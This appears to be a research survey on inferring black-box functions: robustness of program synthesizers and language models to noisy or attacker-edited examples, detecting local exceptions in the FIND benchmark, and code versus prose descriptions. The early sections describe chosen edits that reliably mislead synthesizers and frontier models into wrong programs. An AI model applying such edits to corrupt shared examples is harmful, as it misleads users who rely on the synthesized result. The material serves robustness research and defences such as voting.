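No method can fully avoid this weakness. If we know only that one of the outputs 'Ada' and 'Hopper' is wrong, either program could be the true one. A deterministic method gives the same answer whichever program is true, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases. The only remedies are to collect more examples or to report that the examples are ambiguous.

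### Chosen and random edits compared

Si and Zhang tested the argument with a synthesizer for text editing. The attacker knew how the synthesizer worked and could change one output. For comparison, they tried random typos, random outputs from the attacker's list of possible replacements, and random replacements that changed the text as much as the attacker's edit did. The table shows the percentage of each kind of edit that produced a wrong program.

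| Tasks | Chosen edit | Random typo | Random output from the same list | Random edit of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hand-picked | 100 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| 30 with a margin of 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 30 with a margin of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 with a margin of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 generated at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Si and Zhang picked eight tasks for their small margins. A single edit chosen by an attacker misled the synthesizer on all eight, while random edits did so in 10% to 17% of trials. The attacker never succeeded on the randomly generated tasks, which had more varied examples. A margin of two allows a tie after one edit, so the synthesizer presumably resolved the ties in that group in favor of the true program.

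With two edits, the attacker misled the synthesizer on every task with a margin of two or three. An attacker that picked the most damaging edit at each step never succeeded on these tasks, because the first edit does no visible harm until the second is made. Testing with a weak attack can therefore make a synthesizer look safer than it is.

The limits were equally sharp on public text-editing tasks. With three examples per task, attacks with one edit succeeded on 1 of 79 tasks, and attacks with two edits succeeded on all 79. With five examples, two edits succeeded on none of 66 tasks, and three succeeded on all 66. The margin predicts these results if a rival program differs from the true one on every example. However, for attacks with two or three edits, Si and Zhang tried only two replacements per example, so a wider search might succeed on some of the tasks where these attacks failed.

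On Playgol, a separate collection of tasks, chosen edits succeeded on 8 of the 141 tasks that the synthesizer could handle (5.7%), while 1.0% of random typos succeeded. The danger exists but is uncommon when the examples are varied.

Si and Zhang consider shared spreadsheets, where a colleague or an intruder could alter an example. An investigator that runs the target function directly is less exposed to such changes. The margin is still useful, because a small one means that a single random error could change the investigator's answer.

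### Voting between groups of examples

Si and Zhang split the examples into separate groups and write one program from each, so a wrong example can affect only one program. They run all the programs on the same test inputs, treat programs with identical outputs as votes for the same behaviour, and return the simplest program from the set with the most votes.

If the winner has v votes and the runner-up has w, changing up to (v - w - 1)/2 votes, rounded down, can't alter the result. When five groups all agree, the result stays the same even if two of their votes are bad, but a single bad vote can change a two-to-one result.

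Voting recovered the true program on all 30 tasks with a margin of one, even when the attacker targeted the vote itself. This is weaker evidence for voting than it seems, because only one example separates the true program from its rival in these tasks, and the groups without that example fit both. Those groups presumably produced the true program because the synthesizer's order of preference favoured it. When the order favoured the rival, voting failed completely, as did a method based on Handa and Rinard's count of misses.

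Voting also failed whenever the attacker could control most of the groups. With three public examples in three groups, an attacker could control two of the three votes with two edits, and accuracy fell to zero on all 79 tasks. Keeping the groups secret made no difference. On Playgol, voting returned the right behaviour for 129 of the 141 tasks. The ordinary synthesizer was unaffected on 133, so voting apparently didn't help there, although the two measures differ slightly.

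### Language models given noisy examples

In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each language model ten examples, of which up to three were wrong, and asked it to write a Python function. They warned the models in the prompt that some examples might contain noise. A program counted as correct only if it passed all ten clean tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when the models wrote the function without reasoning first. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places.

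| Model | Task | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | List functions | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | List functions | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | Caesar cipher | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Caesar cipher | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |

Noise steadily lowered the scores on list functions, but its effect on the cipher depended on the model. GPT-4o did slightly better with a little noise, while DeepSeek-V3's score halved when one example in ten was wrong. Reasoning first mostly restored it, to 80.5% of ciphers solved at the same noise level.

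A stable average can hide changes on individual tasks. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, solved 65 of 100 tasks involving a cipher that reverses the alphabet, both with clean examples and with 10% noise. But with noise, it failed 15 of the tasks it had solved with clean examples and solved 15 others that it had failed. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of unstable reasoning. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

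One remedy is to have the model write programs from random subsets of the examples, plus one program from the full set, and then repair the program that fits the most examples overall. Subsets help because some contain no errors. With ten examples, half of all subsets of five contain no errors if one example is wrong, but only about 8% do if three are wrong.

With 10% noise, this method raised GPT-4o's score on list functions to 57.2%, compared with 42.4% for a majority vote over several reasoned answers. Sampling and testing alone reached 54.0%, which was most of the gain. The method counts the examples a program fails to match but doesn't penalize complexity, so if the model wrote a program with a special case for each wrong example, the method would select it.

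Familiarity also mattered. Some tasks required adding numbers in base 7, 8 or 9, and the wrong examples were ordinary decimal sums, which also follow a consistent rule. Even with the new method, GPT-4o solved only 5% of the base-7 tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 96%. GPT-4o often failed because it mistook base-7 addition for base-8 addition or for decimal addition with a constant added.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Si and Zhang tested newer ones on 20 tasks with a margin of one, but asked for the output on a new input rather than for a program. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all fell from 100% to zero after one chosen edit. After the edit, the rival fits every example and the true program doesn't, so the drop doesn't show poor reasoning. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, fell only from 50% to 25%, perhaps because it followed the examples less closely.

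There appears to be no 2026 study in which language models query a noisy function and write a program for it. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) notes that tests like those of Li and colleagues fix the evidence in advance, so the models can't repeat a query to check a suspicious output. The closest test is in NewtonBench (2025), where GPT-5-mini chose its own queries and identified fewer laws even when the noise was very slight.

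## Local exceptions

An investigator can distinguish a *local exception* from random noise by repeating a query. Suppose the target function returns its input unchanged, except that it returns 0 for inputs between 20 and 30. An investigator that tries 25 and gets 0 might suspect a random error. If it tries 25 again and still gets 0, the output is probably part of the function.

This definition applies whatever the cause of the exception. If Vicuna always names the wrong capital for one country, that is also a local exception, even though nobody deliberately added it to FIND.

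An investigator can miss an exception by never testing an input it covers, by dismissing an odd output, or by describing the exception with the wrong boundaries.

### Finding exceptions among numbers

FIND's numeric range, from -128 to 128, is 256 units long. A random query therefore has a 3.9% chance of landing in an exception 10 units wide, and the chance that n random queries include at least one from it is

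```
1 - (1 - 10/256)^n
```

The table gives the results for three widths. FIND's bounded exceptions are between 5 and 20 units wide.

| Width of the exception | Chance of a hit, 20 random queries | Random queries for a 95% chance | Chance of a hit, 20 evenly spaced queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 152 | 39% |
| 10 | 55% | 76 | 78% |
| 20 | 80% | 37 | 100% |

Evenly spaced queries are better for finding local exceptions than random ones, which cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. A grid with steps of 5 will have a point in any exception at least 5 units wide. It takes 52 queries, which an investigator in FIND can make in one round.

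The grid of test inputs has to cover the whole range where exceptions can occur. When GPT-4 investigated the hyperbolic tangent, it tested every whole number from -50 to 50. Exceptions in FIND can start anywhere from -100 to 100, so that grid alone would miss 45% of exceptions that are 10 units wide.

Even a query inside an exception may not reveal it. FIND fills its exceptions with values close to the function's average, so an exception in a constant function would have almost the same values as the rest of the function.

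### Why words have no such grid

A grid of test inputs works for numbers because each exception is an unbroken stretch with a known minimum length. An exception for South American countries would not form an unbroken stretch in an alphabetical list of words, because the countries' names are scattered from Argentina to Venezuela.

One query per continent would find an exception for South America, but FIND's other exceptions include names that begin with T, books written before 1900, operas in Italian and animals that eat meat. Each would need a different set of queries, and the investigator would have to think of the right category first. Random queries don't need a category, but they can easily miss the exception. South America has 12 of roughly 195 countries, so ten countries picked at random have only a 47% chance of including a South American one.

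Arbitrary strings are even harder to check, because there are about 11.9 million strings of five lower-case letters and an exception could affect just one of them. A practical substitute for a grid is to test the inputs that the function will actually receive. This can't reveal exceptions on other inputs, but those matter less to the function's users.

### Odd outputs that the investigator ignores

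Agents can also see important information and fail to act on it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions where agents would find them during a task. On SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, some agents saw the solution and didn't use it. In more than 96% of these cases, their reasoning never mentioned it. An agent could overlook an odd output from a black-box function in the same way, although a planted solution is not an exception to a rule.

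*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) put twelve models in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics, without a research task or hints. Only one model turned its unexpected observations into discoveries.

Closer evidence comes from the ARC grid puzzles. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that reproduce the wrong answers of people and models. They had a language model edit the correct program for each puzzle, and kept the edited versions that produced exactly the same wrong grid as a person or model had. They found such programs for about half of the wrong answers.

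Of the human answers that could be reproduced, 20.9% came from rules that fit some of the puzzle's examples but not all. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red. A frequent wrong answer turned the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but contradicts the third. For the models, the share ranged from 20.2% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort to 40.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model tested. A more accurate model therefore doesn't necessarily make a smaller share of its mistakes this way.

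People's partial rules fit the first examples on the screen more often than the last ones. LeGris and colleagues suspect that people check the examples in order and stop early. The reconstructed programs can't show whether someone noticed an example that contradicted their rule and dismissed it, or never checked that example.

A computer can run a candidate program on every example and list the mismatches. The investigator then can't overlook them, but it still has to decide whether they are noise.

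### Finding the boundaries

When inputs are numbers, the boundaries of a known exception are easy to find. If the output is normal at 15 and abnormal at 20, a boundary lies between 15 and 20. Querying the midpoint halves the interval each time, so six queries narrow it from 5 units to less than 0.1.

When the inputs are words, the investigator has to work out which category the exception covers. If the function returns "undefined" for Peru, Chile and Brazil, the exception could be South America or all of Latin America. Testing Mexico would distinguish the two.

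Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models could infer the rules of altered games from records of play. Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right but did much worse on the special ones. In a dice game, for example, a pair whose third die differs by one, such as 4-4-5, beats an ordinary pair. One proposed rule was that a pair with any third die beats all totals. This rule correctly treats pairs as special but applies to far too many rolls. Queries might have exposed the mistake, but the models couldn't make any.

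An investigator can also report an exception that doesn't exist. Investigators in FIND are asked about intervals with unexpected behaviour, and GPT-4 named the drop in the hyperbolic tangent as one, even though the drop is part of the formula.

### How numeric scores forgive the omission

The following calculations, which are not from the FIND paper, use the function from the start of this section and a candidate program that always returns x. The function returns 0 when x is between 20 and 30, and x otherwise.

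The program is wrong only inside the exception, where its squared error adds up to (30^3 - 20^3)/3 = 6,333. The square of the target adds up to 1,391,768 over the whole range. So

```
NMSE = 6,333 / 1,391,768 = 0.0046
```

This is less than a twentieth of FIND's limit of 0.1. The table shows what happens if the exception is somewhere else.

| Exception | NMSE of a program that ignores it | Result in FIND |
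|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 0.005 | passes |
| 100 to 110 | 0.086 | passes |
| 100 to 120 | 0.21 | fails |

For this function, a program that omits an exception 10 units wide still passes, wherever FIND's generator puts the exception. If the exception is 20 units wide, the program still passes in about four in five cases. The score depends on how large the function's values are inside the exception, which may be unrelated to how much the exception matters.

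FIND also has the investigator give the bounds of any unusual interval. Scoring these bounds would be a more direct test, but the paper's table of success rates has no separate score for them.

### Capitals, except in South America

The prose scores for FIND's factual relations are just as lenient. Of the 75 relations, 50 have an exception, such as South America in the capitals function. The investigator was instructed to look for inputs on which the usual rule fails, but Schwettmann and colleagues report that it missed the exception in almost all cases and described the function much as it described the version without an exception.

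GPT-4's descriptions nevertheless scored slightly higher on relations with exceptions than on those without. To explain these results, Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that the investigator probably tried too few inputs to find the exception, and that the judge's three-way choice makes it easier for general descriptions to score well. A description that omits the exception could pass the eight tests that don't concern it, and would score about 87% on average if the judge guessed on the other two.

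One proposal is to add more tests from inside the exception. Asking GPT-4 to compare descriptions directly didn't solve the problem, because it rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with the exception added.

### Noise, simplicity and exceptions

A search that tolerates noise accepts a few misses so that it doesn't add a special case for every random error. It can therefore overlook a real exception, which also shows up as a few misses. A preference for simple programs also works against including the exception, because describing it takes extra code. FIND's instructions call for both a simple description and any unusual interval.

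Two outputs from inside an exception can be enough to overcome a strong initial preference for the simpler program. Suppose the investigator initially believes that "always return x" is 1,000 times as plausible as the program with an exception between 20 and 30. As in the earlier example with noise, it assumes that each output has a 90% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being any particular wrong value. Each 0 from inside the exception then multiplies the odds in favour of the longer program by 90. The simple program is still about 11 times as plausible after one such output, but after two the longer program is about 8 times as plausible.

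With 20 random queries, an exception 10 units wide produces exactly one odd output 37% of the time, and the investigator then has good reason to treat that output as noise. The exception produces two or more odd outputs only 18% of the time.

Repeating a query that gave an odd output usually shows whether the output is noise or a real exception. Trying nearby inputs then shows how far the exception extends. These checks take a few queries for each odd output, far fewer than repeating every query.

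An investigator that can't make queries has to look for a pattern among the exceptions instead. Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017), in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, designed a method that learns a general rule, then searches for patterns among its exceptions, and among the exceptions to those patterns. If the exceptions are Peru, Chile and Brazil, their shared continent suggests that they are real, because random errors usually have nothing in common. However, the method can't distinguish an exception for a single input from a typo.

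Models may also lean towards simple rules even when no score penalizes complexity. LeGris and colleagues compared programs that reproduced wrong answers with controls that the same editing procedure produced from correct answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the programs for wrong answers were 29.3% shorter than the controls at low reasoning effort and 18.6% shorter at high effort. Both figures come from the same 56 puzzles, which people and every model setting got wrong at least once. More reasoning therefore seems to reduce oversimplification.

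### Settling edge cases where programs disagree

SYNTRA, which Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) present in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, uses disagreements between programs to decide unusual cases. It is meant for tasks like filling in a spreadsheet, where the user gives one example and the other inputs are already visible. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes many programs, and SYNTRA discards those that don't fit the example.
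2. SYNTRA runs the rest on the visible inputs and groups together programs that give the same outputs.
3. It picks the input whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most groups.
4. A language model, usually a stronger one, sees the outputs that the programs propose for this input and chooses the most plausible.
5. SYNTRA discards the groups that disagree, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until one group is left.

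In one task, the example maps "ILP 2009, Leuven, Belgium, July 02-04, 2009" to "Belgium". Another input contains "Corvallis, OR, USA", and some programs return "OR" because they take the text after the city. The model selected "USA" as the output, which eliminated those programs.

The table shows the percentage of tasks in which every output was right, with GPT-4.1 choosing between outputs. Playgol contains text-editing tasks, MBPP+ contains Python exercises, and 1D-ARC is a one-dimensional version of ARC.

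| Method | Playgol | MBPP+ | 1D-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program that fits the example | 66.6 | 70.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 predicts every output itself | 85.7 | 59.7 | 41.9 |
| SYNTRA | 93.3 | 85.9 | 71.8 |

SYNTRA also called GPT-4.1 much less often than direct prediction did, for example 164 times instead of 1,490 on MBPP+. Picking disputed inputs at random gave almost the same accuracy but needed 198 calls.

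These results cover only tasks where the model had written both correct and incorrect programs, so there was always a right answer to find. On the full task sets, with one method of generating programs, SYNTRA raised accuracy from 72.7% to 82.5% on Playgol, from 64.8% to 72.4% on MBPP+ and from 23.9% to 37.8% on 1D-ARC.

SYNTRA never runs the target function, so its answers are guesses about what the user wants. They can be wrong when the input gives no clue. In one example, the target function turned "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" into "wor". The rule was to keep everything before the first capital letter, but the model chose an output that fit a different rule, keeping the first three letters.

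This makes SYNTRA's guesses a poor way to detect local exceptions, because such exceptions are implausible. A model asked for the capital of Peru would choose Lima over "undefined". A black-box investigator can avoid the problem by picking inputs as SYNTRA does but running the target function on them instead of guessing the outputs.

But if every candidate program returns the capital for every country, they all agree on Peru and the method gives no reason to test it. More varied programs may help. Lee and colleagues asked the model to list several distinct algorithms before writing code, which raised the average number of different behaviours among 32 programs from 3.29 to 7.20 on MBPP+. An investigator could also ask for programs with deliberate exceptions, but would still have to think of the right exceptions.

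### Exceptions inside language models

Local exceptions also occur in real networks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It responded to most of them but not to "short".

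A separate feature for "short" had taken over the information about the word's first letter. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features, so it favors one feature that represents both "short" and "starts with S" over two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. They warn that such features give a false sense of understanding.

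Describing the feature as "words beginning with S" would do well on most tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that scoring features one at a time can't detect arbitrary splits like this, because each feature looks sensible on its own. Their tool lets a person compare similar features in pairs. An investigator that could query both features would have a reason to try "short", whereas one with access only to the S feature would probably find that exception only by luck.

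### What the description is worth to someone looking for faults

According to MIT CSAIL, the FIND team hopes that automated investigators will eventually help people check systems such as self-driving cars and face recognition before release. People doing those checks may be looking specifically for the exceptions.

Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. A program that describes the system but omits this fault is right on 99.9999% of inputs. An investigator would need about three million random queries for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but a system that handles a billion inputs would fail about a thousand times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for language models, which can behave safely in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests.

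Some rare faults are easier to find because similar inputs produce milder versions of them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method finds the inputs with the worst results, searches near them for worse ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Three steps with a probability of one in ten each would reach behaviour that occurs once in a thousand inputs. The method needed as few as 200 runs, though its estimates depend on the distribution of prompts. It wouldn't help with the function that returns 0 between 20 and 30, because the outputs at 19 and 31 are normal.

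A description that mentions no rare exceptions is therefore weak evidence that a system has no faults, but it can still help people find them. If the description is a program, they can run it alongside the system on real inputs and investigate every disagreement. This works only if the program is extremely accurate on ordinary inputs. If a fault affects one input in a million, a program that is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

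The investigator can also report which exceptions its queries would have revealed. After testing inputs at intervals of 5, it can say it found no visible exception at least 5 units wide. For the capitals function, it can list the countries it tried, so readers can see whether it tried any in South America.

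## Code compared with prose

If a function maps countries to their capitals except in South America, an investigator that never tries a South American country will miss the exception, whether it writes "maps countries to capitals" or a program that looks up capitals. Changing the form of a description doesn't reveal anything the queries missed, but it does affect how the description can be checked and how easily people can understand it.

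### The arguments for code

A program specifies an output for every input, which makes it easy to prove wrong. When GPT-4 investigated the hyperbolic tangent, it wrote in prose that the function "decreases non-linearly" between its two levels. Many curves fit that phrase, so a reader can't use it to predict the output at a particular point. GPT-4's program had to specify one curve, and it used a parabola.

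The program's precision was false, because GPT-4 had no evidence for a parabola. GPT-4 noted the assumption in a comment beside the code: "Assuming a simple polynomial decrease, this can be further improved". Anyone who ran the program without reading it would see only exact-looking numbers. Code has to specify what happens in every case, even where the evidence doesn't settle it, while prose can leave such cases open. A program could return "unknown" for those inputs, but FIND's scoring rules give no credit for that, so an investigator does better by guessing.

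Another argument for code is that checking it doesn't require a judge, whereas a prose description's score depends on who judges it. Schwettmann and colleagues gave four judge models the same correct descriptions of FIND's string functions and asked them to pick the matching example out of three. Ordinary Vicuna was right 34.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. GPT-3.5 was right 68% of the time, GPT-4 90%, and a version of Vicuna trained for the task 95.6%.

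A program's score still depends on the test inputs and pass mark that people choose. GPT-4's program passed FIND's test even though it put the drop in the wrong place. But anyone who disagrees with those choices can rerun the program with different ones.

Code also states order and boundaries exactly. "Reverse the word and move the last letter on by one" can describe the two steps in either order, but a Python program fixes the order.

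Sometimes a function's outputs give no evidence about the order of its operations. Reversing a word and changing every a to b gives the same result in either order, so an investigator that answers in code has to choose between `reverse_then_replace` and `replace_then_reverse` without knowing which the target function uses. The prose description "Reverses the word and changes every a to b" leaves the order open, so in this case it describes what the investigator knows more accurately.

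People can combine a program with other code. Hayes and colleagues could replace a language model's attention heads with their programs, which is impossible with a prose description. But errors accumulate when programs are combined. If 50 programs are each right on 99% of inputs and their errors are independent, all 50 are right on only about 61% of inputs.

The most serious objection to code is that a program can match a function exactly without helping a human reader understand it. A program that reproduced every bend in the output of one of FIND's small networks would have this problem. Comments can help, but they can be wrong without affecting the program's output. If the aim is for a person to understand the function, one sentence that covers most of its behaviour may be more useful than 300 lines of code that cover all of it.

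### Why GPT-4 scored 0.23 and 0.82 on the same strings

On FIND's string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.23 for its code and 0.82 for its prose. The two tests differ greatly in difficulty, so these scores don't show that GPT-4 describes functions far more accurately in English than in Python.

For string functions, GPT-4 was instructed to write a description in words followed by Python code in the same session, so it had made the same queries and seen the same outputs when it wrote each. The code had to reproduce the target function's outputs exactly, while the description only had to help a judge choose among three examples.

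Suppose the target function reverses a word and then changes every a to b, and the investigator has noticed only the reversal. Its program is wrong on every test word that contains an a. Its prose description is "reverses the word", and the judge might see these three examples:

```
apple -> elppb
house -> HOUSE
table -> tablf
```

The first is the closest match, though it doesn't fit the description exactly. The judge would probably choose correctly in all ten tests, unless another example also came from a function that reverses words. The same incomplete description would then get full marks if written in prose but fail if written as code.

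Guessing also raises the prose score, but after correction for this, GPT-4's descriptions were useful in about 73% of tests, still far above 0.23. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the more forgiving three-way choice.

Some of the gap could reflect a real advantage for prose. GPT-4 couldn't run its program, so it may sometimes have understood the function but made a mistake in the code. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. In the *Hypothesis Search* study, GPT-4 seldom had trouble coding text edits, although it could write several programs for each problem and correct them.

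A fair comparison would test code and prose the same way. Researchers could run the program on the three inputs and see which example its output most resembles, or they could ask a person to predict exact outputs from the prose. There appears to be no published comparison of this kind on FIND. PAU comes closest to the second method because it uses a coding model to turn prose into programs. Those programs got many outputs wrong even when the descriptions were correct, probably in part because the prose left out details.

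### Stating a hypothesis in Python or in words

Geng and colleagues compared code with prose at an earlier stage, while GPT-4o was still choosing its queries. In one version of the experiment, the model queried without stating a hypothesis. In the others, it paused every five queries to describe its hypothesis in words, write it as a Python program, or analyse the data freely. The table shows the scores.

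| Black box | No stated hypothesis | Words | Python | Free analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List programs | 43.4 | 47.6 | 19.2 | 50.8 |
| Formal languages | 24.1 | 28.6 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
| Utility equations | 34.8 | 38.8 | 39.9 | 38.0 |

For list programs, writing Python cut the score by more than half, while writing in words raised it slightly. This is surprising because the hidden functions were themselves short programs.

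The 19.2 comes from a judge model that read each final answer, compared it with the true program and marked it out of ten. Five marks were for specifying the same steps as the true program, and five were for doing so simply, with no unused parts. Nobody ran the final answers, so the 19.2 does not measure how accurate GPT-4o's Python was. Python written by a language model often contains extra checks, such as for empty lists, and a judge could take marks off for these if they carried over into the final answer.

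That penalty could be large. Geng and colleagues don't report the two halves of the mark separately, but if the 43.4 came equally from both, answers that were just as correct but got no marks for simplicity would score 21.7, close to 19.2. This is an extreme case, and writing Python may also have led GPT-4o to worse hypotheses or less useful queries.

The experiment also left out the main advantage of code, which is that a program can be tested by running it. GPT-4o used Python only to state its hypothesis, and Geng and colleagues describe no step in which it ran the program on the examples. The search methods described earlier, such as *Hypothesis Search*, found mistakes by running the program.

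Python did best on the utility equations, but only by about one point. The score there measured the error in the constants, so it didn't depend on a judge's view of the writing.

The study gives some reason to let a model think in words while it explores, at least if the model is GPT-4o and can't run its code, but it doesn't show that a sentence is a better final description than a program.

### A neuron for road transport

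Simulated neurons are the hardest functions in FIND to describe in code. One responds to words related to road transport. In a session printed by Schwettmann and colleagues, GPT-4 tested it with 25 words over four rounds. 'Car' was the only word in the first round to score high, so GPT-4 tried other vehicles next. It concluded that the function is "selective for ground transportation vehicles" and gave cars, buses, motorcycles and scooters as examples.

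FIND doesn't ask for a program here, but an investigator could write one from the same four examples:

```python
ROAD_WORDS = {"car", "bus", "motorcycle", "scooter"}

def word_list(word):
    return 1.0 if word in ROAD_WORDS else 0.0
```

The table compares the two descriptions with the neuron's outputs for ten of the vehicles that GPT-4 tried.

| Word | Neuron | Word list | Is it a ground transportation vehicle? |
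|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.98 | 1 | yes |
| bus | 0.98 | 1 | yes |
| motorcycle | 0.95 | 1 | yes |
| scooter | 0.54 | 1 | yes |
| bicycle | 0.41 | 0 | yes |
| train | 0.13 | 0 | yes |
| airplane | 0.001 | 0 | no |
| helicopter | 0.001 | 0 | no |
| submarine | 0.001 | 0 | no |
| boat | 0.0004 | 0 | no |

GPT-4's phrase is wrong about trains, which travel on the ground but not on roads. GPT-4 had received the low score for "train" before it wrote the phrase, and its final description mentions neither trains nor bicycles. FIND's test would seldom detect this mistake. The difference between "ground" and "road" would matter if a test included a word about railways, but rail transport is only one of the 139 other concepts. If the wrong options come from those concepts equally often, a railway word will appear in roughly one test in 70.

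The word list does better than GPT-4's phrase on these ten words. Its NMSE is 0.12, slightly above FIND's limit for numeric functions. The phrase has an NMSE of 0.40 if a reader takes "yes" to mean 1 and "no" to mean 0. Changing "ground" to "road" in the phrase would correct the error for trains and reduce its NMSE to 0.18.

The word list looks better than it is in this comparison, which covers only words that GPT-4 had already tried. The list returns 0 for 'truck', 'taxi', 'motorway' and even 'cars'. The neuron's average score was 0.79 on the ten related words that people had chosen for this concept. The list would be badly wrong on most of the ones it omits, whereas someone who had read the phrase would probably get most of them right.

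Storing exact scores in the program, such as 0.54 for 'scooter', would remove nearly all of its error on the words in the table but would not improve its predictions for any other word. Adding more words would help, but the list would have no natural end, because the neuron accepts any text and presumably also responds to makes of car, misspellings and words in other languages.

### A program that calls a language model

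Another way to write the program is to put the phrase inside it and let a language model decide which words it covers:

```python
def ask_model(word):
    question = f"Is '{word}' related to road transport? Answer 1 or 0."
    p1, p0 = answer_probabilities(question)
    return p1 / (p0 + p1)
```

Here `answer_probabilities` stands for a call to a language model that returns the probabilities of the answers 1 and 0. Unlike the word list, this program gives a sensible output for 'truck' and 'motorway'. It can also give a value between 0 and 1 for borderline words.

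FIND's simulated neurons are programs of this kind. Schwettmann and colleagues print the file for a neuron that responds to works of fiction, and only the phrase "works of fiction" is specific to that neuron. The other single-concept neurons work the same way, so someone who had read one file could describe another completely by giving its phrase.

With Vicuna and the original wording, a program like `ask_model` would return 0.13 for 'train' and 0.54 for 'scooter', as the neuron does. Another model, or a slightly different question, would probably give other values. Most people would agree that a bicycle is road transport, so the value of 0.41 for 'bicycle' seems to reflect how Vicuna answers the question more than what the phrase means. An investigator that doesn't know which model produces the neuron's values has little chance of matching them.

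The program is only partly readable as a description. Someone who reads it can understand the concept and predict a high score for 'bus' and a low one for 'helicopter', but has to run it to find the score for 'scooter'. They could make the same predictions from the phrase alone. The program also replaces one black box with another, since nobody can work out from Vicuna's 13 billion learned numbers why it scores a scooter above a bicycle.

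The program lets a researcher test the phrase. They can run one version with "road transport" and another with "ground transport" on thousands of words, and see which better matches the neuron's behavior. The two versions would differ on words such as "tram" and "railway". The results partly depend on the model that answers the question, so either the phrase or the model could cause a wrong output. If the program calls a commercial model, it may stop working when the company withdraws that model.

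Programs that query another model about each word have an advantage on FIND's neurons because those neurons have exactly the same structure. A neuron in a real network doesn't work this way, and there may be no short phrase that matches its behaviour.

### Writing programs and predicting answers directly

The coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) provide more evidence on what code handles badly. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 3.1-8B on made-up puzzles of this kind. Some copies learned to write a Python program for the rule, and others learned to produce the answer grid without describing the rule.

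Writing programs solved 38% of 400 puzzles, and direct prediction solved 43%. Together they solved 56.75%, close to the 60.2% that an average person solves. The combined system looked for a program first and used direct prediction only if none of its programs fitted the examples. This order makes sense because programs, unlike direct predictions, can be tested on the examples. Still, about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

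In earlier, smaller experiments, most of the puzzles one method solved were ones the other failed. To check whether this was an accident of training, Li and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points and found much the same division each time. When they sorted puzzles by concept, programs did better at counting, while direct prediction did better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. The road transport neuron is similarly hard to describe in code. Counting takes a few lines of Python, but it is hard to write a rule that decides which words have to do with roads.

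Unlike prose, however, direct prediction leaves no description that anyone could read. The study shows that a network can sometimes apply a rule for which its twin fails to write a program, but not that anyone could put the rule into words. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions and descriptions followed similar trends as list programs became more complex, but the trends differed for formal languages and equations.

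Programs also needed a much larger search. Reaching 38% took 20,000 programs per puzzle. With a few hundred, programs solved 14%, compared with 32% for a version of direct prediction that used less compute. Models from 2026 need far fewer attempts, so the 2024 scores are weak evidence of what either method can do now. The division between counting and perception may still hold, but no newer study has tested it on the same terms.

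### From Python to English instructions

Jeremy Berman's two ARC systems are the best-known case of a switch from code to prose. The first, from December 2024, evolved Python programs and solved 53.6% of the puzzles in a partly private test set. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025) describes a new version that evolved instructions in plain English. It set records by solving 79.6% of the original ARC puzzles and 29.4% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released that year.

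Berman changed to English because many of the rules in ARC-AGI-2 depend on context and would have needed "unwieldy, brittle code". The search itself stayed much the same:

1. Grok-4, a language model from xAI, writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle.
2. Other copies of Grok-4 follow each set on the example grids, and the system scores the results by how many grids, or parts of grids, are right.
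3. If no set is perfect, Grok-4 revises each of the best five after seeing its mistakes.
4. If that fails too, Grok-4 sees five of the best sets together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

English instructions can therefore be scored numerically, but only if a model carries them out. When the output is wrong, the instructions may be wrong or the model may have followed them badly. The first system didn't have this problem, because a computer follows a program exactly.

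The rise from 53.6% to 79.6% doesn't show that English was better, because the language model changed as well. The 2024 system used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which solved only 14% of the puzzles by itself, according to ARC Prize, the competition's organiser. The later system used Grok-4, a much stronger model.

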